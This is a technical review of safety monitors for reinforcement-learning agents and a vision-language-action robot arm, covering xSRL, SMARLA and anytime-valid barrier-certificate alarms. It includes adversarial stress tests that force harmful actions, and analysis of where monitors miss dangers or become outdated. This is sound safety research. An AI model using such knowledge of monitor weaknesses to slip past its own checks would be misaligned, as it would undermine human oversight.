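Estimates for thousands of positions would be hard to read, so Shefin and colleagues build on CAPS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. CAPS takes up to 500 time steps from the agent's runs and clusters similar states, choosing a grouping that predicts the agent's movements well and is still easy to read. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and arrows between the nodes show the agent's actions and how often each leads to the next group. The user supplies simple statements, such as "the agent is near the obstacle", and CAPS combines them into a label for each node.

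xSRL attaches the average task and risk estimates to each node. If a safety policy can take over, xSRL also labels each arrow a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group. An operator can then follow a typical run from start to goal and see where the risk rises and which policy is in control there.

The averages can hide small dangerous areas. If a group contains nine positions with a risk of 0.05 and one with a risk of 0.95, the node shows an average of 0.14. With a threshold of 0.2, the group looks safe even though the monitor would intervene in one of its positions.

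The average also covers all the actions the policy might take, so each node gets one risk value instead of one for each action. The graph therefore can't show whether a substitute is safer than the action it replaces. The critic could provide that comparison, because it can score any action in any state. A display such as "proposed action 0.62, substitute 0.08" would need no further training.

### Where the substitute action comes from

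The designer chooses a risk threshold by testing several values in each environment. As in Recovery RL, a separate safety policy acts whenever the critic's estimate for the proposed action exceeds the threshold.

Shefin and colleagues take their safety policy from AdvEx-RL, a method for agents under attack that Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The method first trains an adversary, a policy rewarded for causing collisions, and then trains the safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible. An agent can avoid imitating the adversary and still fail to reach safety, so the training also favors actions with a low expected cost. The safety policy gains experience of dangerous positions by practicing from states that the adversary, the task policy or random actions have reached. Thananjeyan and colleagues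 collected examples of accidents for Recovery RL, but AdvEx-RL does not need anyone to do this.

Rahman and colleagues prove that moving away from the adversary's behavior reduces the probability of a violation, but they assume that the adversary is optimal and that every state has at least one safe action. The second assumption fails for the car mentioned earlier, which was speeding two feet from the wall and had no safe action left.

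The agent can also get stuck in a loop if the safety policy steers it away from an obstacle and the task policy steers it back. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 test runs and found none. However, their monitor used the adversary's critic to decide when to intervene. xSRL uses a critic for the task policy, so it may switch policies at different moments and would need its own test.

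xSRL's rule also accepts the safety policy's action without checking it. Comparing the critic's estimates for both actions first would catch some bad substitutions, although only if the critic is right about them.

Shefin and colleagues tried SQRL and the recovery policy from Recovery RL as alternatives to the AdvEx-RL safety policy. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL to make training itself safer. SQRL trains a policy and a risk critic together where failures do little harm, then uses the critic to reject risky actions while the policy learns a harder task. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot practiced at 0.3 meters per second before learning to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster task, about a third as often as a robot trained without the critic. In a task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits,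 the agent took a longer route around the pits at a risk threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

SQRL produces a new policy, so it isn't an external monitor. Including it shows how a patched agent compares with one that learned its task and safety together.

### Forcing mistakes in risky states

To find weaknesses, Shefin and colleagues record 500 runs and use the graph to pick out the states with the highest risk. They then record another 500 runs in which the adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action in those states, and summarize these runs in a second graph. A developer can compare the two graphs to see where a bad action leads to higher risk or a collision, and where the agent recovers by itself.

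The unpatched agent's safety score fell by about 72% when the adversary acted at a rate of 50%. This figure appears only in the paper's introduction, and the description of the experiment lists rates of 0, 25, 75 and 100%. The score, which comes from Rahman and colleagues, measures how much of the maximum run length passes before a collision, and a run without one scores 100%. A 72% drop therefore doesn't mean that 72% of runs ended in a collision. A fall from 100% to 28% could mean that every run ended after 28% of the available time, or that 72% of runs ended almost immediately while the rest finished safely.

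Under the same attack, the agent patched with AdvEx-RL lost the least safety. The SQRL agent and the agent patched with Recovery RL lost more, but less than the unpatched agent.

AdvEx-RL had an advantage in this comparison because the adversary that chose the harmful actions also came from AdvEx-RL, whose safety policy had learned to do the opposite of such an adversary. An earlier experiment, in which Rahman and colleagues also replaced actions with random ones, partly addresses this objection. AdvEx-RL still did best, with safety above 75% under both adversarial and random actions. Recovery RL came second, particularly at high rates of interference.

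The stress test finds places where a bad action, such as one caused by an attacker or a faulty motor, does serious damage. It doesn't show that the policy would choose a bad action there by itself. For a robot that nobody can tamper with, a developer would learn more from the collisions in the first 500 runs.

It is also unclear how much the graph contributes. Forcing the same number of harmful actions in randomly chosen states would show whether the graph had found the real weak points, but the main paper has no such comparison. The patch doesn't depend on the graph or any weaknesses found with it, because the monitor checks the critic's estimate at every step. Safety in this system therefore comes from the risk critic and the safety policy, although Shefin and colleagues' subtitle calls it "a product of explainability". The graph may still help a developer decide that a patch is necessary.

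### How closely the graph matches the agent

An explanation has high fidelity if it agrees with what the agent does. Shefin and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 time steps for each agent and averaged the results for five graphs. The table shows how often the graph correctly predicted the agent's action and the policy that chose it, and the normalized error in the two estimates.

| Agent | Action correct | Deciding policy correct | Risk error | Task reward error |
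|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 63.4% | – | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Unpatched, under attack | 42.8% | – | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Patched with AdvEx-RL | 34.25% | 59.2% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Patched with Recovery RL | 31.7% | 94.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | – | 62.8% | 25.6% |

In their introduction, Shefin and colleagues claim a risk error below 33.5%, even under attack, but only the agent patched with AdvEx-RL meets that figure. The error for the other four ranges from 43.1% to 62.8%.

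The graph predicts actions best for the unpatched agent, but is still wrong more than a third of the time. For the patched agents, it is wrong about two thirds of the time. An operator could still use the graph to see the general route and the risky areas, but not to predict the next move.

The graph named the right policy 94.7% of the time with Recovery RL but only 59.2% of the time with AdvEx-RL. The Recovery RL score is less impressive than it looks. Shefin and colleagues explain that the task policy made most of the decisions there, so a graph that labeled every arrow a "task decision" would also have scored well.

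Shefin and colleagues attribute SQRL's high risk error to its joint training, which makes it hard to separate safety from the task. They recommend keeping the safety policy separate. The comparison partly supports this advice, but Recovery RL also has a separate safety policy, and its risk error is higher than the unpatched agent's.

### What people learned from the explanations

In a first study of this kind, Rahman and colleagues showed 41 online workers a similar graph. About 70% correctly judged whether the attacked agent would end up in danger without the safety policy, and about 85% correctly judged whether it would with the policy. The study didn't compare the graph with other kinds of explanation, so it couldn't show whether the graph was better.

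Shefin and colleagues added that comparison in a study of 270 students and online participants, divided into nine groups of 30. Each participant saw one of three explanations (the critics' values at risky moments, the CAPS graph, or the xSRL graph that combines them) for one of the three protected agents. Participants also watched videos of the agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection. They then answered three questions about the agent, with and without protection: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They were also asked whether the protected or unprotected agent was safer.

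| Result | Critic values alone | Graph alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unprotected agents | 48.14% | 60.37% | 60.37% |
| Correct answers, protected agents | 68.88% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Picked the safer agent, AdvEx-RL | 40% | 83.3% | 70% |
| Picked the safer agent, Recovery RL | 93.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Picked the safer agent, SQRL | 76.7% | 80% | 83.3% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation works best, but their evidence is weak. Ninety people answered three questions for each type of explanation, so the scores of 77.4% and 73.7% represent 209 and 199 correct answers out of 270. A difference of ten answers could easily arise by chance, and the main paper reports no significance test. There was no difference for the unprotected agents. The advantage of a graph over the critics' values alone is larger, at 33 answers for the unprotected agents.

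A separate breakdown in the paper probably contains a misprint. It lists a score of 40.2% for the graph alone on the agent patched with Recovery RL, which would reduce the graph's average over the three protected agents to 64.5%. An average of 73.7% requires a score of about 67.8%, or 61 of 90 answers. The lower figure would make the combined explanation look much better than the graph alone.

Overall, people picked the safer agent slightly more often with the graph alone (76 of 90 choices) than with the combined explanation (73 of 90). The difference was largest for AdvEx-RL, where 25 of 30 people chose correctly with the graph and 21 of 30 with the combined explanation. Only 12 of 30 chose correctly with the critics' values alone, which is no better than guessing.

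The videos may also have influenced these choices, since they had already shown participants one agent failing and the other succeeding. A group that saw only the videos would have shown how much the explanations added. Most participants were not developers, so the study can't show whether the graph serves its main purpose of helping developers find and repair weaknesses.

### Whose future actions the critic assumes

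The risk critic's estimates assume that the original policy keeps acting. Once the patch is in place, that assumption is wrong, because the safety policy takes over whenever the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the agent is approaching a narrow gap, and the proposed action brings it safely to the entrance. From there, the original policy would hit the wall with probability 0.4, and the safety policy with probability 0.02. The critic rates the proposed action at 0.4 (the discount over one step makes little difference), so a monitor with a threshold of 0.2 intervenes immediately. It could have waited, because it would have intervened at the entrance anyway. The early override may keep the agent from reaching a goal on the other side, and a display of "40% risk" would greatly exaggerate the danger to the patched agent.

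The error can also make an action look safer than it is. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a harmless state or to one where the original policy has a risk of 0.3. The critic's estimate is 0.15, so the monitor permits the action. In the second state, the monitor hands control to the safety policy. If the safety policy collides half the time there, the action's true risk is 0.25, which is above the threshold.

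A critic that learns from a reckless policy may exaggerate risk, rating a careful action as dangerous because reckless actions followed it in the data. Srinivasan and colleagues recognized this problem and therefore train the SQRL critic on the policy's behavior after the critic has filtered its actions. Recovery RL's critic likewise covers both of the method's policies. The AdvEx-RL critic instead estimates risk as if the adversary will act next. In the gap example, it would give a risk close to 1 if the adversary could reach the wall. A higher threshold can compensate for some of this pessimism.

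A developer could repair xSRL by recording runs of the patched agent and retraining the risk critic on them, leaving the trained policy unchanged. The new critic would change the points at which the safety policy takes over, so this might take several rounds. The original critic would still be useful for an audit, because it shows where the trained policy would be in danger without a monitor.

### When the critic misses a danger

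xSRL relies on the same critic to trigger the override, to supply the risk values in the graph and to choose the states for the stress test. If the critic gives a dangerous position a risk of 0.05, the monitor lets the agent continue, the graph shows little risk and the stress test skips the position. None of these steps would reveal the mistake. In the cleaning-robot study, by contrast, Storm calculated the risk independently of the language model that wrote the explanations.

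Missed dangers are most likely where the critic has little data. A well-trained policy rarely collides, so its runs contain few examples of collisions. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that training on examples of violations beforehand was critical to good performance, though in one task 1,000 recorded steps were enough. Srinivasan and colleagues' guarantees for SQRL assume that the critic's estimates are correct and that its training data cover the states and actions it later evaluates. The paper leaves unfamiliar situations to future work, but an attack or a faulty motor can easily push an agent into one.

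Even a reasonably accurate critic may be sensitive to the threshold. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned critics with the exact answer for a simple moving object. A critic trained the same way as SQRL's identified most of the safe states, but how well it separated them from unsafe ones depended heavily on the threshold.

The fidelity scores don't establish whether xSRL's critic is accurate, because Shefin and colleagues compare the graph's risk values with "those from the agent's policy", which could mean either the critic's estimates for individual states or the costs that actually followed. If it means the critic's estimates, a low error shows only that the graph summarizes the critic well.

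A developer with a simulator can test the critic by starting many runs from positions across the area, including positions the critic rates as safe, and counting the collisions. If 1,000 runs each start with an estimated risk of 0.05, the collisions should total about 50 after applying the critic's discount to each one. A second critic could help during operation. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate, which makes the monitor more cautious when one critic misses a danger. Showing the operator both estimates would also reveal where the critics disagree.

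## Predicting violations early without access to the policy's internals

xSRL trains a separate network to estimate danger. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, instead look for signs of danger in the trained policy's own estimates of future reward. Their monitor, which has the same name as the paper, only detects. At every step, it predicts how likely the current run is to end in a safety violation.

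### What a tester can see

Testers and safety engineers often lack full access to an agent's internals and training data, according to *Safety Monitoring of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024). For example, a company may buy a trained agent from a supplier that keeps the network and its training data secret. An earlier paper by the same group, *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), considers a supplier that provides an agent along with some recorded runs.

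SMARLA is a "black-box" monitor in that it doesn't need the network's weights, design or training data. But it does need the network's Q-values, which are its reward estimates for every available action, and a supplier might keep those secret too. Unlike COOL-MC, SMARLA needs no environment model, but it works only with policies that learn Q-values, choose from a fixed list of actions and never choose at random.

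### From reward estimates to a probability

An agent may pass through hundreds of thousands of different states, too many for the monitor to learn about individually. SMARLA therefore sorts them into groups called abstract states. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a,

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the groups are. Suppose there are two actions and d is 5. A state with Q-values of 12 and 18 gives the pair (3, 4), and so does a state with 14 and 16, so they share a group. A state with 14 and 21 gives (3, 5) and belongs to another. A smaller d preserves more detail but leaves fewer examples in each group.

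SMARLA describes each run by a list with one entry per abstract state, which is 1 if the run has visited that state and 0 if it has not. The list doesn't record the order of the visits. SMARLA then trains a random forest on safe and unsafe runs described this way. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the runs. Each tree classifies a run as safe or unsafe, and the share of trees that classify it as unsafe is the predicted probability of a violation. During a new run, SMARLA updates the list and recomputes this probability at every step, which takes a few milliseconds.

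The forest is trained on complete runs but makes predictions on unfinished ones, which can cause errors early in a run. In one version, which counted visits to each abstract state, some settings of d produced a high predicted probability of a violation at the very start. A likely reason is that a collision ends a run early, so a run that has just begun resembles one that crashed. Zolfagharian and colleagues had to exclude those settings.

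Q-values can reveal danger only if danger affects reward. It does in all three test tasks, because a violation either brings a penalty or ends a run that was still earning reward. If a cleaning robot lost no reward for scratching the furniture, its Q-values might give no sign that a scratch was coming.

### Results in three tasks

In SMARLA's version of cart-pole, the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the center. A falling pole ends the run but doesn't count as a violation. In mountain car, a weak car rocks back and forth in a valley to climb the hill on the right, and it must not cross the left border. In the highway task, a car drives quickly along three lanes for up to 30 steps and must not collide. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested each monitor on 1,000 new runs by the same policy.

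| Task | Training runs (unsafe) | Abstract states | Violations predicted | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2,200 (215) | 1,659 | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 |
| Mountain car | 2,200 (279) | 13,171 | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 |
| Highway | 4,000 (222) | 136 | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 |

The highway monitor missed about a third of the violations, although its overall accuracy was about 97%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 94.1%, because 941 of the 1,000 runs were safe. Only about half of the highway alarms were correct. (The exact share is between 47% and 56%, since the 40 predicted violations may leave out runs in which the alarm sounded and then stopped.)

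The SMARLA monitor caused at least part of the weaker highway result, although Zolfagharian and colleagues write that it did not. When they changed its features to count visits, a score that gives safe and unsafe runs equal weight rose from about 85% to 91.9% by step 20, but false alarms also rose from 46 to 67.

Cart-pole and mountain car may also be unusually easy to predict. In their standard versions, an action always has the same effect in the same state, so if the policy never chooses at random, the starting state determines how the run will end. On the highway, new vehicles come into range during the run. In one example, the agent moved into the right lane and sped up before a slower car appeared ahead, so a monitor could hardly have predicted the collision at step 3. The predicted probability began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14.

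### When to raise the alarm

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three decision rules, all with a threshold of 50%. One uses the predicted probability itself. The others use the upper or lower end of a 95% confidence interval around it,

p ± 1.96 · σ / √m,

where p is the average vote, σ the standard deviation of the votes and m the number of trees. The results in the previous table use the upper end.

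| Task | Value compared with 50% | Average step of alarm | Average steps left | Fewest steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Upper end | 41.4 | 104.5 | 67 | 11 |
| Cart-pole | Probability | 48.8 | 96.5 | 46 | 2 |
| Cart-pole | Lower end | 56.9 | 83.4 | 8 | 0 |
| Mountain car | Upper end | 21.0 | 74.2 | 57 | 2 |
| Mountain car | Probability | 32.5 | 62.7 | 32 | 1 |
| Mountain car | Lower end | 44.4 | 50.8 | 19 | 1 |
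| Highway | Upper end | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1 | 46 |
| Highway | Probability | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1 | 40 |
| Highway | Lower end | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1 | 38 |

In cart-pole, switching from the upper to the lower end removed all 11 false alarms and shortened the average warning by only about 21 steps. But the shortest warning fell from 67 steps to 8, or from 1.34 to 0.16 seconds at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. That is too short for an engineer who needs half a second to stop the cart, so the shortest warning matters as well as the average.

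In every highway run, the lower end reaches 50% later than the upper end, if at all. Its alarms still appear earlier on average, probably because it missed some violations that the upper end caught late, and its average leaves those out.

The paper's abstract says that SMARLA predicts violations about halfway through a run. For the highway, that means about three steps before the crash.

The confidence interval measures only the precision of the trees' average prediction, although Zolfagharian and colleagues treat it as a range for the true probability of a violation. If 100 trees each vote "safe" or "unsafe", the three rules raise the alarm at 41, 50 and 60 "unsafe" votes. With 400 trees, the upper-end rule needs about 45% of the votes instead of 41%, even if the extra trees add no information about the agent.

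An engineer can get the same trade-off by moving the threshold directly. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried thresholds of 25% and 75%. The lower one gave earlier warnings but more false alarms, while the higher one gave later warnings and missed more violations. They recommend starting at about 50%, but they compared the settings on the same 1,000 runs they used to report results, so performance on new runs could be somewhat worse. Some alarms for robot policies guarantee a limit on false alarms over a whole run, but none of these settings does.

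### False alarms when violations are rare

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of the unsafe runs but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It raises 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or 28%, are correct. In general,

share of correct alarms = p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · f),

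where p is now the share of runs that are unsafe, c the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of safe runs that it flags.

About 10% of the cart-pole test runs were unsafe, and 90% of the alarms were correct. With the same detection and false alarm rates, about 63% of the monitor's alarms would be correct for a policy that failed in 2% of runs, and about 8% for one that failed in 0.1% of runs.

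Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. A car that slows down slightly after each of 49 false alarms loses little time, but 49 emergency stops on a highway could cause accidents. In the 2% example, at least half the alarms would be correct only if the monitor flagged no more than about 1.9% of safe runs.

### What should happen after an alarm

SMARLA doesn't propose a substitute action. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest handing control to a human driver or applying automatic brakes, but they let every test run continue to its end. The experiments therefore measure how much time remained before a violation but don't test whether any response would have prevented it. On the highway, about three steps remained, which might not give a human driver time to take over.

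The forest can't easily choose a substitute either, because it rates the run so far and not the available actions. To compare braking with changing lanes, the monitor would need a model to predict where each leads. A designer could instead hand control to a backup policy whenever the alarm sounds. But the dangerous abstract states would remain in the list even after the backup policy prevented a violation, so the alarm might continue until the system cleared the list.

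### What the abstract states could tell an engineer

A warning such as "71% chance of a violation" doesn't explain why a violation is likely, but the abstract states behind it could. The 2022 testing paper shows this with decision trees learned from the same kind of list of abstract states, taken from cart-pole runs. One rule predicts a violation if a run visits abstract states 12 and 23 but not 5.

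The researchers interpreted the groups by looking up the typical position, speed and pole angle in each. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right. The agent has to push right to save the pole, which takes the cart over the border. In group 5, the cart is also to the right of center, but the pole leans less and there is still room to recover. For groups 12 and 23, a monitor could show this message: "The cart is near the right border and the pole is leaning right. Catching the pole will probably take the cart off the track."

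This explains the danger and suggests that straightening the pole earlier would have helped. But someone still has to interpret the groups by hand, using records of the physical state, and the interpretation is less reliable when a group mixes different situations. The highway monitor puts 115,730 observed states into 136 groups, an average of about 850 each.

The cart-pole rules had a median precision of 98.75%, so almost all the runs they flagged were unsafe. However, half of the runs in that data were unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 62%. The 98.75% figure was also measured on complete runs, so it doesn't show how early a rule could give a warning.

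### After the policy or the environment changes

SMARLA's abstract states depend on one network's Q-values. Suppose a supplier retrains the cart-pole policy and every Q-value rises by 0.2. The policy still chooses the same actions, because their ranking hasn't changed. But the monitor groups states using a d of 0.11, so every state moves to a different group. Some of the new groups may represent other situations in the forest's training data, and others may not appear there at all.

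SMARLA ignores unfamiliar groups. Ignoring them worked in the experiments, where such groups were rare, but after retraining it could leave the forest with almost no information. Zolfagharian and colleagues mention stopping the run as an alternative. An engineer could also count the unfamiliar groups and treat a sudden increase as a sign that the monitor is out of date.

That count might not reveal a change in the environment. If a car's brakes wear out, the car needs more room to stop, but the unchanged policy gives the same Q-values for the same distances and speeds. The monitor therefore finds only familiar groups and reports a low probability.

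Some newer monitors describe states in ways that depend less on the network. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2025) also assumes limited access to internals and training data, but forecasts a safety metric over time. A metric such as the distance to the next car would keep its meaning after retraining. *ProbGuard* (2025), which monitors agents built on language models, groups states using knowledge of a task such as driving. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and raises an alert when the probability of staying safe falls too low. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a separate Markov model for each category of task to look up the probability of a violation within a set number of steps, and can suggest a safer action in response.

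Groups based on the task would be easier to explain and would remain valid if the Q-values changed. But a Markov chain learned from an agent's runs describes the agent and its environment together, so its probabilities can still become outdated when either changes. An engineer would need new runs to correct them.

Collecting unsafe runs takes longer as the policy improves. SMARLA's cart-pole monitor learned from 215 of them. Collecting that many would take about 10,750 runs with a policy that fails 2% of the time, and about 215,000 with one that fails 0.1% of the time.

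## An alarm that stops a robot arm, and what updating the policy adds

SMARLA's thresholds don't guarantee a limit on false alarms, and in its tests every run continued after the alarm. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their monitor limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. On a simulated robot arm, they measured what happened when the alarm stopped the arm and when they used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands.

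### What a barrier certificate promises

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state x a number and meets three conditions:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every state outside the safe set.
- From any state in the safe set, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than B(x).

If all three conditions hold, a run that starts in state x₀ leaves the safe set with probability at most B(x₀). In the treatment model from the first section, the death risks of a policy that begins with a0 form a certificate: 0.14 in state 0, 0.2 in state 1, 1 for death and 0 for survival. Their average stays the same from one step to the next, which the third condition allows. A certificate may overstate the risk, so an engineer can look for one without computing every risk exactly. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) credits the idea to Prajna and colleagues and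 notes that failing to find a certificate doesn't prove a system unsafe.

For a complicated system, engineers can train a neural network to act as B. The network may be wrong from the start because its training data cover only some states. In one of Cao and colleagues' test systems, a learned B was below 0.127 in a state where its average next value was above 0.132. A correct certificate can also become wrong when the system changes. If the true probability of death from state 1 rose to 0.5, the average next value there would be 0.5, but B would still be 0.2.

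### How the evidence builds up

The designer can build the first two conditions into the network, so the monitor tests only the third. It keeps a running score M, which starts at 1. After each step, it computes the change in the barrier value,

δ = B(new state) − B(old state),

and updates the score:

M(new) = M(old) × (1 + λδ).

It raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm probability that the designer will accept.

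M works like the money of a gambler who bets that B will rise, with λ as the size of the bet. Before observing the next state, the monitor sets λ to the smallest of S/Q, a fixed cap of 100, and 1/B(x). S is the sum of past changes in B and Q is the sum of their squares, with older changes counting less. If S is negative, the monitor sets λ to zero. The 1/B(x) limit keeps M from becoming negative.

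In the following invented run, α is 0.1, so the alarm sounds when M reaches 10.

| Step | B | Change δ | Bet λ | Factor 1 + λδ | Score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | +0.04 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.16 | +0.08 | 12.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | +0.24 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 10 |

The alarm sounds at step 4, while B is still well below 1. If B had fallen back to 0.08 at that step, the factor would have been 0.5 and the score would have dropped from 4 to 2. A brief fluctuation in B therefore has little lasting effect on the score, while a steady rise multiplies it.

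### Checking at every step

Small chances of a false alarm add up over a run. With 300 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 95%. An anytime-valid monitor keeps the chance of any false alarm below a fixed limit, however often it checks and whenever it stops.

If the certificate is valid, betting on B to rise cannot make a profit on average, so the average score M is at most 1 whatever the stopping rule. A monitor that stops as soon as M reaches 10 can therefore do so in at most one run in ten, because otherwise the average would be above 1. In general, Ville's inequality states that the probability of M ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Cao and colleagues checked this bound on a small system with a valid certificate and an α of 5%. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, and the highest alarm rate from any state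 was 0.9%.

The limit applies to a single run. To limit the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs to 10%, an engineer could divide α by 100, but the score would then have to reach 1,000 instead of 10.

A "false alarm" here also means an alarm raised while the certificate is valid, whether or not the run is in danger. In another test, an added disturbance made a valid certificate invalid. The alarm sounded in 47% of runs, correctly detecting the invalid certificate, but none of them left the safe set, so the alarms were wrong as warnings of a violation. If a learned certificate is already invalid on a healthy system, the guarantee does not limit how often the alarm sounds there.

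### A policy that learned from demonstrations

The robot arm runs on π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The policies in the earlier sections learned by trial and error, whereas π0.5 learned to act from recorded robot demonstrations. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, started with a model trained on images and text from the web, then trained it to reproduce the demonstrated actions and to do related tasks such as describing images and naming the next subtask. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) reports that most policies of this kind still learn mainly by imitation, although some developers add reinforcement learning, as in *π*0.6* (2025).

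Cao and colleagues ran π0.5 in LIBERO, a simulator for robot manipulation, using the LeRobot software library. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a version of π0.5 trained further on LIBERO data, but Cao and colleagues don't say which version they used. The monitor needs only the resulting states, so it would work the same way for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The barrier network needs 134 numbers from the simulator, including the positions and speeds of the joints and the positions of the objects. A physical robot would have to estimate the object positions from its cameras. The researchers trained one barrier for each task on 20 runs without faults and 120 constructed unsafe states, then left it unchanged. They estimated the barrier's average next value from a single observed step, and acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily produce a valid certificate.

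### Stopping the arm

The arm had three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Leaving a box-shaped workspace counted as a violation. To create failures, the researchers introduced six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and a fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Ten starting positions for each task and fault gave 180 faulty runs of up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds.

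When the alarm sounded, a protective stop replaced the policy's action, setting the motion command to zero and locking the joints with brakes. Evaluating the barrier and updating the score took 0.42 milliseconds per step (0.43 in the abstract), less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds available.

The alarm didn't sound in any of the 30 runs without a fault, and the arm completed 26 of them. The table gives the results for the 180 faulty runs.

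| Result | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 (46.1%) | 19 (10.6%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| Completed the task | 12 (6.7%) | 10 (5.6%) | 101 (56.1%) |
| Raised an alarm | 137 (76.1%) | 137 (76.1%) | 33 (18.3%) |

Stopping the arm when the alarm sounded prevented about three quarters of the violations. In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm sounded at step 154, and without the stop the arm would have left the workspace at step 206, 2.6 seconds later. Most of the remaining violations happened before enough evidence had built up to trigger the alarm. With the strongest push on the drawer task, and with the two largest rotations on the bowl task, the arm could leave the workspace within 35 to 39 steps.

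The researchers had already made the alarm more sensitive by using a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10 by the end of the run. In the invented example, this would have raised the alarm at step 3. It also raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. A constant threshold of 10 keeps the limit at 10%, but 40 of the 180 runs then left the workspace despite the stop, about twice as many as with the rising threshold.

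A much simpler monitor could stop the hand whenever it came within a few centimeters of the edge of the box. It might even catch some of the fast exits, but Cao and colleagues don't compare their monitor with such a simple one. A learned barrier is more clearly useful where the distance to danger is hard to measure.

### What the stop costs

Cao and colleagues write that the stop sacrifices the task for safety. A locked arm can't finish its task, but in these runs the stop prevented only two completions, because the faults had already ruined most of the other attempts. Both were in runs with the 10-newton push, which never drove the arm out of the workspace, so all 15 alarms it caused were unnecessary for preventing a violation. Across all six faults, at least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs where the arm would have stayed inside the workspace.

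False alarms matter more when most runs succeed. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated when it is worth stopping a robot, resetting it and trying again. They assumed that a typical successful run is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. A failed run of π0.5 then wastes about 0.2 resets, while a false alarm wastes more than one. About 11% of runs failed, so even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it flagged no more than 2.0 to 2.4% of the successful runs. Cao and colleagues' 30 runs without an alarm can't establish a rate that low, since the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. But every failure in *RESCUE* was a timeout that damaged nothing. If leaving the workspace could injure someone or break the arm, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

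A different substitute action might save the task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed runs from saved points, with and without a short scripted maneuver in which the arm paused, released any object it was gripping and drew back before the policy resumed. With OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action policy, 14 of 66 failed runs had a saved point from which the policy was likely to succeed without the maneuver, and 33 had one from which it was likely to succeed with the maneuver. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failed runs had such a point, with or without the maneuver.

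### What the update changes

The "updated policy" in the table is still the original π0.5 network. Cao and colleagues added a correction that changes its horizontal commands before they reach the arm. From the 20 runs without faults, they first learned how a healthy arm responds:

movement = G₀ × command + Λ₀ × previous movement + c₀.

They then recorded three more runs with each fault on each task and estimated new values G and c from them. The correction sends

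G⁻¹ × (G₀ × original command − (c − c₀)),

which should make the faulty arm move as a healthy one would have. If a command to go right now moves the hand left, the correction reverses the command. If a constant push adds 0.3 centimeters of movement per step and the policy wants to move 0.5, the correction asks for 0.2. The procedure is the same for every fault and doesn't need to be told which one is present.

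This raised the number of completed tasks from 12 to 101, well short of the healthy arm's success rate of 87%. The improvement probably depends on the choice of faults, since a formula of this kind can describe a rotation or a constant push almost exactly. The formula would help less with a joint that sticks unpredictably. Cao and colleagues don't say whether the protective stop was active during the updated runs, so the correction alone or both together may have reduced the violations to one.

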